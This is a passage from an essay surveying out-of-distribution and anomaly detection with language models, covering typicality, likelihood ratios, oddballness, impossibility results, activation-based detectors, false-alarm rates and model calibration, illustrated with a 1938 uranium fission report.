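CIFAR-100 consists of similar photographs of other kinds of object, so it is a near-OOD test, and all three methods perform close to chance on it. A typicality test would probably do as badly on the uranium report, because writing "barium" instead of "radium" barely changes the average surprisal, and ordinary chemistry papers surely differ from one another by more than that.

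Typicality also faces a theoretical objection, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) raise in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. The typical set is only one of many small sets that contain nearly all the probability. Replacing one sequence of 90 heads in the biased coin's typical set with the sequence of a hundred heads gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. Size and probability therefore give no reason to prefer the original set, and the reason to find a hundred heads suspicious must come from something else.

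A hundred heads in a row from a coin supposed to land heads 90 percent of the time is suspicious because we know how people cheat with coins. A two-headed coin always lands heads, so it is about 38,000 times more likely than the biased coin to produce this result. If one coin in a thousand has two heads, a hundred heads in a row makes it about 97 percent likely that this is one of them. A particular mixed sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails is much less probable from the biased coin than a hundred heads, but it arouses no suspicion because nobody makes trick coins that always produce that sequence.

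A likelihood ratio builds this kind of comparison into the detector. It scores an input by

log₂ *p*normal(*x*) − log₂ *p*background(*x*),

where the background is a second distribution that stands for the anomalies, and a low score means that the background accounts for the input better. If both distributions are exactly right, a result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test catches more anomalies at the same rate of false alarms. If the background is wrong, there is no such guarantee. A test for coins with two heads would pass a fair coin that gave 50 heads and 50 tails, because a coin with two heads can never produce a tail.

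For images, researchers have tried backgrounds such as a model trained on deliberately altered copies of the normal images, a general-purpose image compressor, and a model of a very broad collection of pictures. The choice greatly affects how well detection works. The ratio in the table, which uses altered copies, is the best of the three methods on faces and the worst on house numbers. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, also found that methods based on altered copies fail for certain OOD collections. For language, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, object that methods comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version of it assume that the base model covers every anomaly.

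In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend the ratio as a principled method rather than a fix for a flawed one. The uneven results are compatible with that view, because a method that requires its user to describe the anomalies will do badly when the description is wrong. The user can at least see what the description was.

Oddballness works on single tokens. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, begin with the card game bridge, where every deal has a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁸ and yet no deal is strange for that reason. An improbable token should count as odd only when some other token was much more probable. After "I was born in", the name of any small village has a low probability, because there are so many villages. After "I was born in New" and before "City", anything except "York" is odd. Their measure adds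 up how far each more probable outcome exceeds the one that occurred:

oddballness of outcome *i* = Σⱼ max(0, *p*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ).

If three outcomes have probabilities 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, the least likely outcome scores (0.7 − 0.05) + (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.85. The middle one scores 0.45, and the most likely scores 0. In the bridge example all the probabilities are equal, so every deal scores 0.

Graliński and colleagues used the measure to find grammatical mistakes in learners' writing, with no training for the task beyond setting a threshold. It did better than plain probability with every language model they tried. Using the measure instead of probability raised F0.5, a score out of 100 that penalises false alarms more than missed errors, from 38.9 to 40.5 on an English collection with GPT2-XL, and from 41.9 to 46.6 on Czech with Mistral 7B. These gains are modest, and a system trained on marked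 errors scored 72.9 on the same English texts.

Oddballness suits the uranium report better than an average over the whole text does. If a model gave "radium" a probability of 0.9 and "barium" 0.001, "barium" would score about 0.9, at or near the thresholds that Graliński and colleagues used for English. But a misprint in the same place would score just as high. The measure also can't detect the hundred heads, because it never counts the most likely outcome as odd, so no head in the sequence stands out.

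### No score works against every alternative

All these repairs help with some anomalies and fail on others. Zhang and colleagues prove that any detector that judges one input at a time has this problem, even if it has perfect knowledge of what is normal. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. A detector turns each input *x* into a score φ(*x*) and flags the input if the score falls in some range.
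2. Assume that some different inputs share a score, and that this happens often enough to have a probability above zero.
3. Construct a second source of inputs by taking the normal source and shifting probability between inputs that share a score. The total probability of each score stays the same.
4. The new source differs from the normal one, but its scores follow exactly the same distribution. Whatever range the detector flags, it flags the same share of inputs from both sources, so its AUROC is 0.5.

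With the biased coin, surprisal depends only on how many heads there are. A machine could produce the usual numbers of heads but always put the heads before the tails. Neither a detector based on surprisal nor a typicality test could tell this machine from the coin, because both use only surprisal. A detector that also looked at the order of the tosses would catch the machine, but other machines could fool it.

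The assumption in the second step leaves a small loophole, since a detector might give every possible input its own score. Even that detector would have to accept some inputs, and it would never flag a source that produced only those.

According to the theorem, every detector has some source that defeats it. Different detectors may be defeated by different sources, and a detector may still be useful against the anomalies someone cares about. Another fair objection is that the sources in the proof only produce normal inputs in unusual proportions, so a single sentence from one of them may contain nothing to detect.

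But the same thing can happen with anomalies that matter. The test that Priestley and Lavoisier used gave nearly the same result for oxygen as for ordinary air, and more careful measurement would not have helped them much. Priestley's later version, which used more nitric oxide, was in effect a different test.

The proof does not depend on what computes the score. It covers both detectors that read a network's internal activations and a chemist who reads reports one by one and decides which to take seriously. It therefore does not support the claim that people can recognise the unprecedented while models trained on text cannot. People also need assumptions about which oddities are worth attention, though theirs may be better than a model's.

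### Whether a better model would solve the problem

Zhang and colleagues think that likelihood probably fails on house numbers in the image experiments because of faults in present models, and would work if the model were good enough. They argue that a house number would never turn up among the CIFAR-10 photographs, however many one collected. A perfect model would therefore give house numbers no probability and separate the two collections without error.

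They show with a small calculation how a very good model can still get this wrong. Suppose there are a million possible normal inputs, all equally likely, and 10,000 OOD inputs that never occur normally. A perfect model gives each normal input a probability of one in a million. A slightly worse model spreads 1 percent of its probability evenly over the OOD inputs and the rest evenly over the normal ones. Each OOD input then has a probability of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, while each normal input has only 0.99 in a million, so every OOD input is more probable than every normal one. Yet 99 out of 100 inputs that the model generates are normal, and its average surprisal on normal inputs has risen only from 19.93 to 19.95 bits. If there were only 100 OOD inputs, moving 0.01 percent of the probability would be enough.

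This matters for language models because next-token training minimises average surprisal on the training text. An error that barely changes this average has little effect on training, even if it reverses the ranking of normal and abnormal inputs. So a model's success at predicting text is weak evidence that its probabilities will identify abnormal inputs, and researchers have to test that separately.

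Zhang and colleagues fixed an image model's failure to detect unfamiliar images by training it against the kind it would meet. Trained only on pictures of clothing, the model scored an AUROC of 0.097 at distinguishing clothing from handwritten digits. When they also trained it to assign digits a lower likelihood, the AUROC rose to 1.000, and the likelihood of clothing fell only slightly. The model had been capable of separating the two, but ordinary training had not led it to do so.

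Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model's likelihoods would be an unreliable guide to anomalies, because the likelihood of continuous data depends on how one chooses to represent the data.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides *x* between 0 and 1 centimetre, and the density of side lengths is 2*x*, so that larger cubes are more common. (A density gives probabilities only once it is multiplied by a range of values.) Small cubes have the lowest density and look anomalous. Someone else describes the same cubes by the area of a face, *z* = *x*². To convert a density, one divides it by the rate at which the new quantity changes with the old one, here 2*x*, which gives

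2*x* / 2*x* = 1.

Now every cube has the same density and none looks anomalous. A third person uses the volume, *x*³, which changes at a rate of 3*x*². The density becomes 2*x*/(3*x*²) = 2/(3*x*), so the smallest cubes have the highest density. All three people know exactly how often cubes of each size occur.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any continuous density that is above zero everywhere and almost any ranking of the inputs, some reversible change in how the inputs are described makes the density produce that ranking. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. A typicality test uses the same density and has the same weakness. Likelihood ratios avoid it because the change divides both densities by the same factor, but they require "an explicit guess on how the anomalies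 should be distributed".

The proof does not carry over directly to text. Strings of tokens have probabilities rather than densities, and renaming the strings does not change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this, but argue that text has a similar problem because someone has to decide which inputs count as the same. Their examples include how to divide text into tokens and which language to write in.

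When a detector uses average surprisal per token, the choice of tokeniser can change how it ranks texts. Suppose two reports have thirty tokens each, with a total surprisal of 90 bits for the first and 96 for the second. The averages are 3.0 and 3.2, so the second report looks stranger. A different tokeniser might split the second report's chemical names into more pieces, giving it forty tokens while the first still has thirty. If the totals stayed the same, the second report's average would fall to 2.4, and it would look more normal than the first. Averaging over bytes avoids this problem.

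Paraphrase causes a deeper problem. Chemists could report barium among the products of uranium in thousands of ways, and each exact wording has a tiny probability. The probability of the claim is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings, which cannot be worked out from any one of them. A common claim in an awkward sentence can therefore have a higher surprisal than a revolutionary claim in a plain one. The theorem about densities does not apply to text, but its practical lesson largely does, because a sentence's probability is not a reliable measure of how probable its claim is.

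The two papers also disagree about whether normal and anomalous inputs overlap. Zhang and colleagues assume that house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs don't overlap, though they admit that nobody can test this. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the pixels would make the two collections overlap. For text, overlap is hard to deny. Almost any sentence might appear in ordinary writing as a quotation, a joke or a mistake, and a chemist in 1938 could have reported barium because a sample was contaminated. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can separate single inputs without error when normal and anomalous inputs overlap, so even a perfect language model would sometimes misclassify them.

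### When a detector can learn from normal examples

A detector usually has to learn what is normal from a limited number of examples, without seeing any anomalies. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a paper they presented in 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when this can succeed. They call detection learnable if some training method gets closer to the best available detector as the number of normal examples grows. The method must do this for every combination of normal and anomalous data that the user considers possible.

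Detection is provably not learnable if every combination of normal and anomalous data is possible. A simplified case shows why overlap between the two is a problem. Suppose half of all normal reports mention an unexpected element, usually because of contamination. In one world, anomalous reports never mention such an element, so a good detector should let reports that do through. In another world, every anomalous report mentions one, and half of all incoming reports are anomalous. The best choice there is to flag every report that mentions one, because letting them through would miss every anomaly, while flagging them would raise a false alarm on only half the normal reports. The normal examples are identical in both worlds, so a training method that uses only those examples can't distinguish the two, however many examples it has.

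Even when normal and anomalous inputs never overlap, detection is not always learnable. Fang and colleagues show that, in this case, detection with fully connected networks (a basic type of neural network) is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Language models technically meet this condition, because they have a fixed list of tokens and a maximum input length. But a list of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵⁰ different strings of thirty tokens, and a training corpus contains only a tiny fraction of them. The guarantee concerns what happens as examples accumulate without limit, so it is of little use for such a corpus.

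Some of their results are more encouraging. They identify conditions under which detection is learnable when there are finitely many possible normal distributions, which they consider realistic because people have a finite number of data sets. They also conclude that a detector can learn to recognise far-OOD images, which differ clearly from the normal ones in both content and style. This fits the common finding that far-OOD inputs are easier to detect than near-OOD ones. They advise designing different methods for different situations rather than expecting one to work everywhere.

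### Naming the anomalies

Given these results, the claims "language models can detect anomalies" and "language models cannot detect anomalies" are both incomplete. Either might be true of misprints and false of contradictions with nuclear physics. A testable claim would specify the class of anomalies, the normal inputs they are compared with, and the rate of false alarms the user will accept.

Researchers who say that their detector needs no assumptions have usually made some. Ganguly and colleagues built a filter for harmful chatbot requests that learns only from safe ones, and they describe it as "making no assumptions about the form of adversarial inputs". But they also write that such inputs must depart from the patterns of natural language to work, which is an assumption about their form, though it may be a good one for many attacks. Their mathematical results likewise cover particular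 ways in which harmful requests can differ from safe ones, such as falling partly outside the region where safe requests lie. A harmful request that matched safe ones in every respect the filter measures would pass.

For scientific anomalies, accepted theory can supply the assumption. If physics firmly predicts that the product will be a heavy element such as radium, a detector can look for reports of anything else. This is a version of Kuhn's point about expectation, since a precise prediction also determines what would violate it. One could therefore ask a model what result it expects before showing it the report, then compare the two. The comparison would be unaffected by the rare surnames and misprints that raise the surprisal of the text, but it would still miss puzzles that violate no prediction, such as the equality of inertial and gravitational mass.

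Scientists can also get around part of the limit by testing many outputs from the same source, because the theorem of Zhang and colleagues is about judging a single input. A test can then compare the outputs' overall pattern with the normal one. The machine that always puts heads before tails could be mistaken for the coin on one toss, but not on a hundred. Hahn and Strassmann repeated their chemical tests for the same reason, because contamination could explain one trace of barium much more easily than a trace that kept coming back.

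## The view that pretraining at scale supplies a detector

If every detector needs assumptions about which differences matter, a pretrained language model may be a good source of those assumptions. To predict the next word well, a model has to keep track of whatever affects that word, including the subject, the style and what the writer has already claimed. A model that predicts many kinds of text must encode many of their regularities in its activations. When a new text breaks those regularities, the activations it produces should look unusual, and a simple calculation may be enough to pick it out without labels or examples of anomalies. A larger model should encode more regularities and so make a better detector.

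Barkley and colleagues defend a version of this argument. They claim that frozen representations, the vectors of activations that a pretrained model produces without further training, already separate normal inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. The idea is several years old. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, credit Dan Hendrycks and colleagues with early evidence, in 2020, that pretrained transformers are good at detecting OOD text. (Transformers are the type of network behind current language models.)

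The argument partly answers Le Lan and Dinh, who proved that a density can rank the same inputs in almost any order, depending on how the inputs are described. A supporter of pretraining can accept this and reply that learning to predict text teaches a network a description in which the ranking is useful. But the theorem of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath still applies, and two texts with the same vector get the same score however good the network is.

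### Distance from normal activations

The usual detector for frozen representations measures a Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis. It compares a new text with the average of a reference set and takes account of how the reference texts vary. In the version that Barkley and colleagues use, the steps are:

1. Run each of *N* normal texts through the frozen model, which produces a vector for every token. Average those vectors to get a single vector *z* for the text. For the largest language model in their study, *z* contains 2,560 numbers.
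2. Average the vectors of all the reference texts to get the mean, *μ*.
3. Compute the covariance matrix *C*, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together: *C* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*z*ᵢ − *μ*)(*z*ᵢ − *μ*)ᵀ + λ*I*. The last term adds 0.0001 to each entry on the diagonal, so that the matrix has an inverse.
4. Score a new text by its squared distance from the mean, *d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*), and flag it if the score is above a threshold.

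A case with only two numbers shows what the covariance does. Suppose *x* measures how technical a text is and *y* how formal it is. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation in the reference set is 0.8, so technical texts are usually formal. The formula then becomes

*d*² = (*x*² − 1.6*xy* + *y*²) / 0.36.

A very technical and very formal text, at (2, 2), scores about 4.4. A very technical and very casual text, at (2, −2), scores 40. Both are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the casual one scores higher because it breaks the pattern. The numbers inside a real network rarely have such clear meanings.

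The Mahalanobis detector only flags texts that are too far from the mean, so it misses those that are abnormally close to it, a gap like the one that let through a hundred heads in a row. If 2,560 independent numbers each follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every vector of those numbers lies about √2560 ≈ 51 from the mean. A vector exactly at the mean would be extraordinary, but the detector would give it a score of 0, the most normal score possible.

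Barkley and colleagues' other detector, ReSCOPED, can catch such a vector. It trains a small diffusion model on the reference vectors to estimate how steeply their density changes around any point, and how that slope itself changes (the curvature). It then computes

*T* = (steepness)² / curvature.

In the bell-curve example, *T* is the squared distance from the mean divided by 2,560. It is close to 1 for normal vectors, 0 at the mean and large far from it. ReSCOPED flags a text whose *T* is rare among the reference texts, whether high or low. Real activations do not follow this pattern, but Barkley and colleagues report that the values of *T* for normal activations still cluster.

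### Results from small frozen models

Barkley and colleagues tested the two detectors on 59 pairings of a network with a detection task. Only eight of these involve language: four models on two datasets. CLINC150 contains requests to a virtual assistant, and the OOD requests are ones that it has no function for. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and its OOD texts come from other collections. The models are BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which has about 110 million parameters, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The AUROCs were:

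| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On CLINC150, both detectors improve with each increase in model size, and the gap between them is almost zero even at the smallest size. On SST, the Mahalanobis score dips before it rises, and the smaller BERT beats all three sizes of Qwen3, so a bigger and newer model is not always a better detector. The clearest effect of scale on SST is that ReSCOPED catches up with the Mahalanobis score, with its deficit shrinking from 0.175 to 0.058 and then to 0.002.

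The frozen 4-billion-parameter model also beat the best fine-tuned version of BERT on CLINC150, 0.903 to 0.821, but lost to it on SST, 0.951 to 0.981. A frozen model can therefore do well, but the comparison does not show that fine-tuning has become unnecessary, because the models themselves also differ.

The other 51 pairings use images, where the trend is stronger. Likelihood, typicality and a likelihood ratio all performed close to chance on the near-OOD test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.864, 0.923 and 0.970 on that test with three increasing sizes of Meta's DINOv3 image network. On two harder collections of photographs, its average score rose from 0.707 to 0.887, and the gap between the two detectors fell from 0.093 to 0.005. But the score for house numbers fell with scale, from 0.997 to 0.983.

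DINOv3 learned from a vast collection of photographs, which very likely included most of the kinds of object in both CIFAR collections. These gains could therefore come partly from its having learned about both.

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as representations improve. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, found something similar across news, social media and scientific publications. They tested a range of detectors on vectors from older language models, from Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and from OpenAI's embedding models. The quality of the vectors largely determined the results. Deep-learning detectors did no better than simple ones such as *k*-nearest neighbours, which scores a text by its distance to the *k*th closest reference text. They also found that the results varied in only a few independent ways, so one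 can predict how a detector will do on a new dataset from a handful of measurements.

### Models with up to 65 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues tested larger models, the four sizes of Meta's original LLaMA. They used the last token's vector rather than an average. For far-OOD tests, they took newsgroup posts or film-review sentences as normal and texts from other datasets as OOD. Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis detector scored at least 0.99 at every size, so increasing the model's size could barely improve the score.

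Their near-OOD tests were harder. They took the banking requests in CLINC150, treated half the request types as normal and the rest as OOD, and did the same with travel requests. The last two columns below give the share of OOD requests that the Mahalanobis detector missed when its threshold let 95 percent of normal requests through.

| Parameters | Banking AUROC | Travel AUROC | Banking, missed | Travel, missed |
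|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.896 | 0.895 | 57% | 68% |
| 13 billion | 0.905 | 0.942 | 41% | 49% |
| 30 billion | 0.895 | 0.926 | 47% | 46% |
| 65 billion | 0.951 | 0.959 | 26% | 18% |

The largest model is clearly the best, but the 30-billion-parameter model has a lower AUROC than the 13-billion one on both tests and does no better than the smallest model on banking requests. The largest model's result gives the argument from scale some support, but it does not establish a trend. Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning greatly improved near-OOD detection, so pretraining had not supplied everything the detector could use.

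The models' output probabilities were much less informative. Liu and colleagues also scored each text by the probability LLaMA gave to its most likely class label. With newsgroup posts as the normal texts, this method scored between 0.44 and 0.62, while the distance between activations scored at least 0.995. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had trained the frozen models to assign those labels. Still, the activations can separate two kinds of text when the outputs barely do, so it remains unclear whether a model acts on the difference.

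The models in these studies are small or old by 2026 standards. If the trend continues, today's largest models should do better on near-OOD text, but that is an extrapolation from uneven results.

### The pretrained model as a background

A pretrained model can also supply the background for a likelihood ratio. Zhang and Wischik, who had earlier defended such ratios in principle, tried this with others. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned a language model on the normal texts and compared its probabilities with those of the original:

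*S*(*x*) = *p*pretrained(*x*) / *p*fine-tuned(*x*).

A high value means fine-tuning on the normal texts made *x* less probable, so *x* is probably not one of them. The reasoning is that OOD inputs to a text system are usually meaningful language rather than random characters, and a model trained on trillions of tokens approximates meaningful language in general.

One test used newsgroup posts as the normal texts and film-review sentences as the OOD texts. Likelihood alone, computed with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, had an AUROC of 0.008, because almost every film sentence received a higher likelihood than almost every newsgroup post. This is an extreme form of the likelihood paradox. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same texts. With complete film reviews as the OOD texts, the AUROC was again 1.000 for the ratio and 0.755 for likelihood.

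Length probably explains much of the difference. A sentence from a review is much shorter than a typical newsgroup post, and total surprisal grows with length. Suppose a film sentence has a surprisal of 85 bits under the fine-tuned model and 80 under the original, while a newsgroup post has 780 and 900. Total surprisal wrongly ranks the post as far stranger. The ratio ranks them correctly because fine-tuning raised the film sentence's surprisal by 5 bits and lowered the post's by 120.

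Short questions provide less text from which to calculate the ratio, so Zhang and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model answer them and scored the question and answer together. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, one of their models, which specialised in mathematics, calculated that 60 percent of the states have one. The irrelevant arithmetic helped to show that the question was outside the model's specialty.

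Zhang and colleagues report that this ratio does better as models grow, which supports the argument from scale, although others had found it inferior to a rival method with smaller models. But the background model's training text also limits the method. For the uranium report of 1939, the background model would be trained on general writing up to 1938 and the fine-tuned one on chemistry papers from the same period. Neither set of texts would describe a uranium nucleus splitting, so both models might give "barium" a very low probability. If the word carried 10 bits under each model, it would contribute nothing to the ratio. The method detects text that departs from chemistry towards some other kind of writing, which a report of a discovery in chemistry may not do.

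### One strange word in an average

Reducing a text to one average vector can hide what is strange about it. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every text has two tokens, each represented by a vector of two numbers. In normal texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In OOD texts, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). All the texts have an average near (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can tell the two kinds apart, although their tokens are easy to distinguish.

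The uranium report has a similar problem. If "barium" replaced "radium" in a thirty-token sentence and only that token's vector changed, the average vector would move by one-thirtieth of the change. A language model's vectors for later tokens also depend on the word, so the real shift could be larger, though not necessarily large enough to detect.

Hofmann and colleagues replace the plain average with a weighted one. Their detector learns a set of directions from normal texts and gives more weight to tokens whose vectors match them. When all the weights are equal and there are enough directions, it reduces to the Mahalanobis detector.

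They tested it on a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news articles. The OOD texts included articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The difference between BBC and CNN articles matters in practice, because earlier researchers had seen a model of this kind respond to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.690 and the weighted one scored 0.975. The weighted detector therefore used a lot of information that averaging had discarded.

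It helped much less with a model that translates English into French. On one collection of news sentences, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.491, which is about chance, and the new detector scored only 0.564. The new detector's score rose to 0.646 when it used the vectors from the model's translations. Across eight OOD collections, the best version still accepted an average of about 70 percent of OOD texts when its threshold was set to accept 95 percent of normal texts.

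The translation model was small and its training specialised, so these results do not contradict what Barkley and colleagues found with Qwen3. But they make it risky to conclude that the choice of detector no longer matters. Barkley and colleagues averaged the token vectors for both of their detectors, so the agreement between the detectors could not show what information averaging had removed.

### Where more pretraining added little

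Some anomalies break patterns that a model can learn almost entirely from the reference set. *AnoLLM* (Tsai, Teng and colleagues, 2025) turns the rows of tables into sentences and fine-tunes a language model on the normal ones. In the paper's example, most purchases are small and made in California, so a purchase of 1,599 in Delhi stands out. The anomaly score is the fine-tuned model's surprisal, averaged over 21 random column orders so that the result doesn't depend on any single order.

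The method beat all its rivals on six datasets that mix text, numbers and categories, and matched the best of them on thirty that are mostly numerical. But Tsai and colleagues used models with only 135 and 360 million parameters, because larger ones gave little improvement. This is understandable, since extra information about Delhi does not help much if the pattern is that this customer shops in California, which the model learns from the table.

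Another approach prompts a language model to judge whether a text belongs with the others, without using activations. This has worked well on some benchmarks, but Barrett, Bajaj and Kingan (2025) had mixed results in *Can LLMs Find a Needle in a Haystack?*, where they used language models to find text that did not fit the overall topic. The models beat the alternatives when the task was treated as classification with one rare class, but did markedly worse on the unsupervised version. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the concept of an anomaly "may somehow elude the LLM reasoning process".

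That explanation is speculative, but it is compatible with the results from frozen models. A researcher who computes a Mahalanobis distance has already decided what counts as normal and how to measure a departure from it, so the model only has to supply the vectors.

### Unlike the reference set or unknown to the model

OOD in these tests means unlike the reference set, as it did with the film reviews that Shaheen and Mendelson used. In Liu and colleagues' banking test, "What is in my bank accounts?" is an OOD request, although LLaMA's training text surely contained many questions about bank balances.

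A detector can also miss content that was absent from training. For example, a customer might ask to transfer money to a bank that opened after the model's training ended. The request closely resembles other transfer requests, so the detector would probably not flag it. High scores on these benchmarks therefore show that a model's activations can separate kinds of text it has already learned about, but they are weak evidence that the activations would flag a fact absent from its training.

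This hardly matters for a company's chatbot. A bank's chatbot should reject a request for a pancake recipe whether or not the model knows how to make pancakes. Barkley and colleagues propose checking a request before the model begins its answer, which adds only about 5.4 milliseconds with ReSCOPED.

Even for models with open training data, a sample of the pretraining corpus would probably be a poor reference set for finding facts that are new to the model, because its breadth makes unusual reports look ordinary. Suppose the word "barium" moves a chemistry report's vector by 4 units in some direction, and the other directions don't matter. If the reference set consists of similar chemistry reports, which vary by 1 unit in that direction, the squared Mahalanobis distance is (4/1)² = 16. If it contains everything from sermons to car manuals and varies by 10 units, the squared distance is (4/10)²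 = 0.16.

Hofmann and colleagues also point out that a large language model is trained in several phases, so it is unclear which phase's distribution should count as normal.

A narrow reference set, such as earlier reports of bombarding uranium with neutrons, is more promising. Using it would assume that the products should resemble the earlier ones, and pretraining might supply a vector that makes the product easy to identify. The report of barium could then stand out, but so could a report that used a new instrument or had been clumsily translated into English.

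Researchers could test this with pairs of reports that have the same style and subject but different results, one expected and one contrary to accepted theory. Neither the reports nor the contrary results could appear in the model's training text. The detector would have to score the contrary reports higher without also flagging every harmless change. The benchmarks above do not require this, because they vary the topic, the type of request or the source.

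### Alarms when anomalies are rare

The largest Qwen3 model achieved an AUROC of roughly 0.95 on SST. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC could catch about 90 percent of anomalies while also flagging 15 percent of normal inputs.

Now suppose that one input in a thousand is an anomaly. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 anomalies, and the detector catches 90 of them. There are also 99,900 normal inputs, and it flags 14,985 of those. The share of alarms that are correct is

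90 / (90 + 14,985) ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percent. For half of the alarms to be correct, with 90 percent of anomalies still caught, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 15 percent to about 0.09 percent.

AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, so it can be high even when anomalies are so rare that most alarms are false. In Liu and colleagues' study, the best Mahalanobis result for banking requests came from the 65-billion-parameter model, which caught about 74 percent of OOD requests while flagging 5 percent of normal ones. If one request in a thousand were OOD, only about 1.5 percent of its alarms would be correct. OOD requests are much more common in CLINC150, but even there the largest Qwen3 model, with an AUROC of 0.903, had an average share of correct alarms of only about 68 percent over the full range of detection rates.

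Several detectors might do better than one. Barkley and colleagues point out that running more than one on the same activations would take little extra computation. In the example with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, an alarm multiplies the odds of an anomaly by 0.90/0.15 = 6. If four independent detectors all raised an alarm, odds of 1 to 999 would rise to 1,296 to 999, or a probability of about 56 percent. However, all four would raise an alarm for only about 66 percent of anomalies, since 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

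The calculation assumes that the four detectors' errors are independent. That is unlikely because they all use the same vectors, so a misprint that changes a text's vector could trigger a false alarm in all four.

A weak detector can still save work. Someone who read only the flagged inputs would find 90 percent of the anomalies by reading about 15 percent of the original pile. Most of those inputs would be unusual for unimportant reasons, such as a misfiled document or an odd writing style. Hofmann and colleagues observe that engineers usually remove anomalies from their data, whereas novelties deserve study, and they leave telling the two apart to a later step.

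## Whether a language model registers its own ignorance

The detectors that Barkley and colleagues tested read a model's activations without affecting its answer. A model registers its own ignorance only if the information they detect also affects what the model does. It might spread its probability over several answers, refuse to answer, or write that something is odd.

Most experiments on this concern ordinary gaps in knowledge, such as the birthplace of an obscure basketball player. The uranium report is a harder case because the model would have to notice that a result contradicted what it had learned.

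### Confidence and correctness

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. In that paper, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) began by measuring the calibration of base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers it assigns a 70 percent probability are right. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size.

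Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell too, and the largest model seemed biased against choosing that option. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help. This matters for anomalies because "none of the above" is the right response to an event that no existing account allows for.

A model can also be well calibrated and still fail to recognise questions that its training did not cover. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90 percent confidence. Ninety-five concern facts from before its knowledge cut-off, and 90 of those are right. The other five concern later events, and all are wrong. The model is right 90 times out of 100, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level, even though it was as confident about the later events as about the earlier facts.

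Kadavath and colleagues also had the models answer a question and then judge whether the answer was true. When the largest model was given 20 examples in its prompt, the answers it rated as more likely true than false were correct much more often than its answers overall. This counts against the strongest form of Sutton's claim that a model trained only to imitate cannot evaluate what it writes. But the questions had accepted answers, and the models judged their own answers less well than those of smaller models.

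Another experiment tested whether a model could predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and recorded the share that were right. They added an output to the network and fine-tuned the whole model to predict that share. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing questions the 52-billion-parameter model could usually answer from those it could not.

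| Test questions | Fine-tuned on trivia only | Fine-tuned on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia alone, the model gave uniformly low scores to questions that asked for a passage's last word, including those it could answer. Training on that task largely solved the problem, but nobody can train a model on kinds of question that have not yet arisen. The word problems are a better guide to how a model handles new kinds of question, because neither version of the model had trained on them.

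A model might predict which questions it will answer correctly by learning which ones are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions reflect some self-knowledge, though apparently not much. The predicted chance of success also rose when the prompt included a document that answered the question.

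Kadavath and colleagues also found that their models looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but flattening the models' probabilities by a fixed amount largely repaired this. OpenAI found a similar loss of calibration in GPT-4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts from before and after reinforcement learning.

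### Directions for familiar and unfamiliar names

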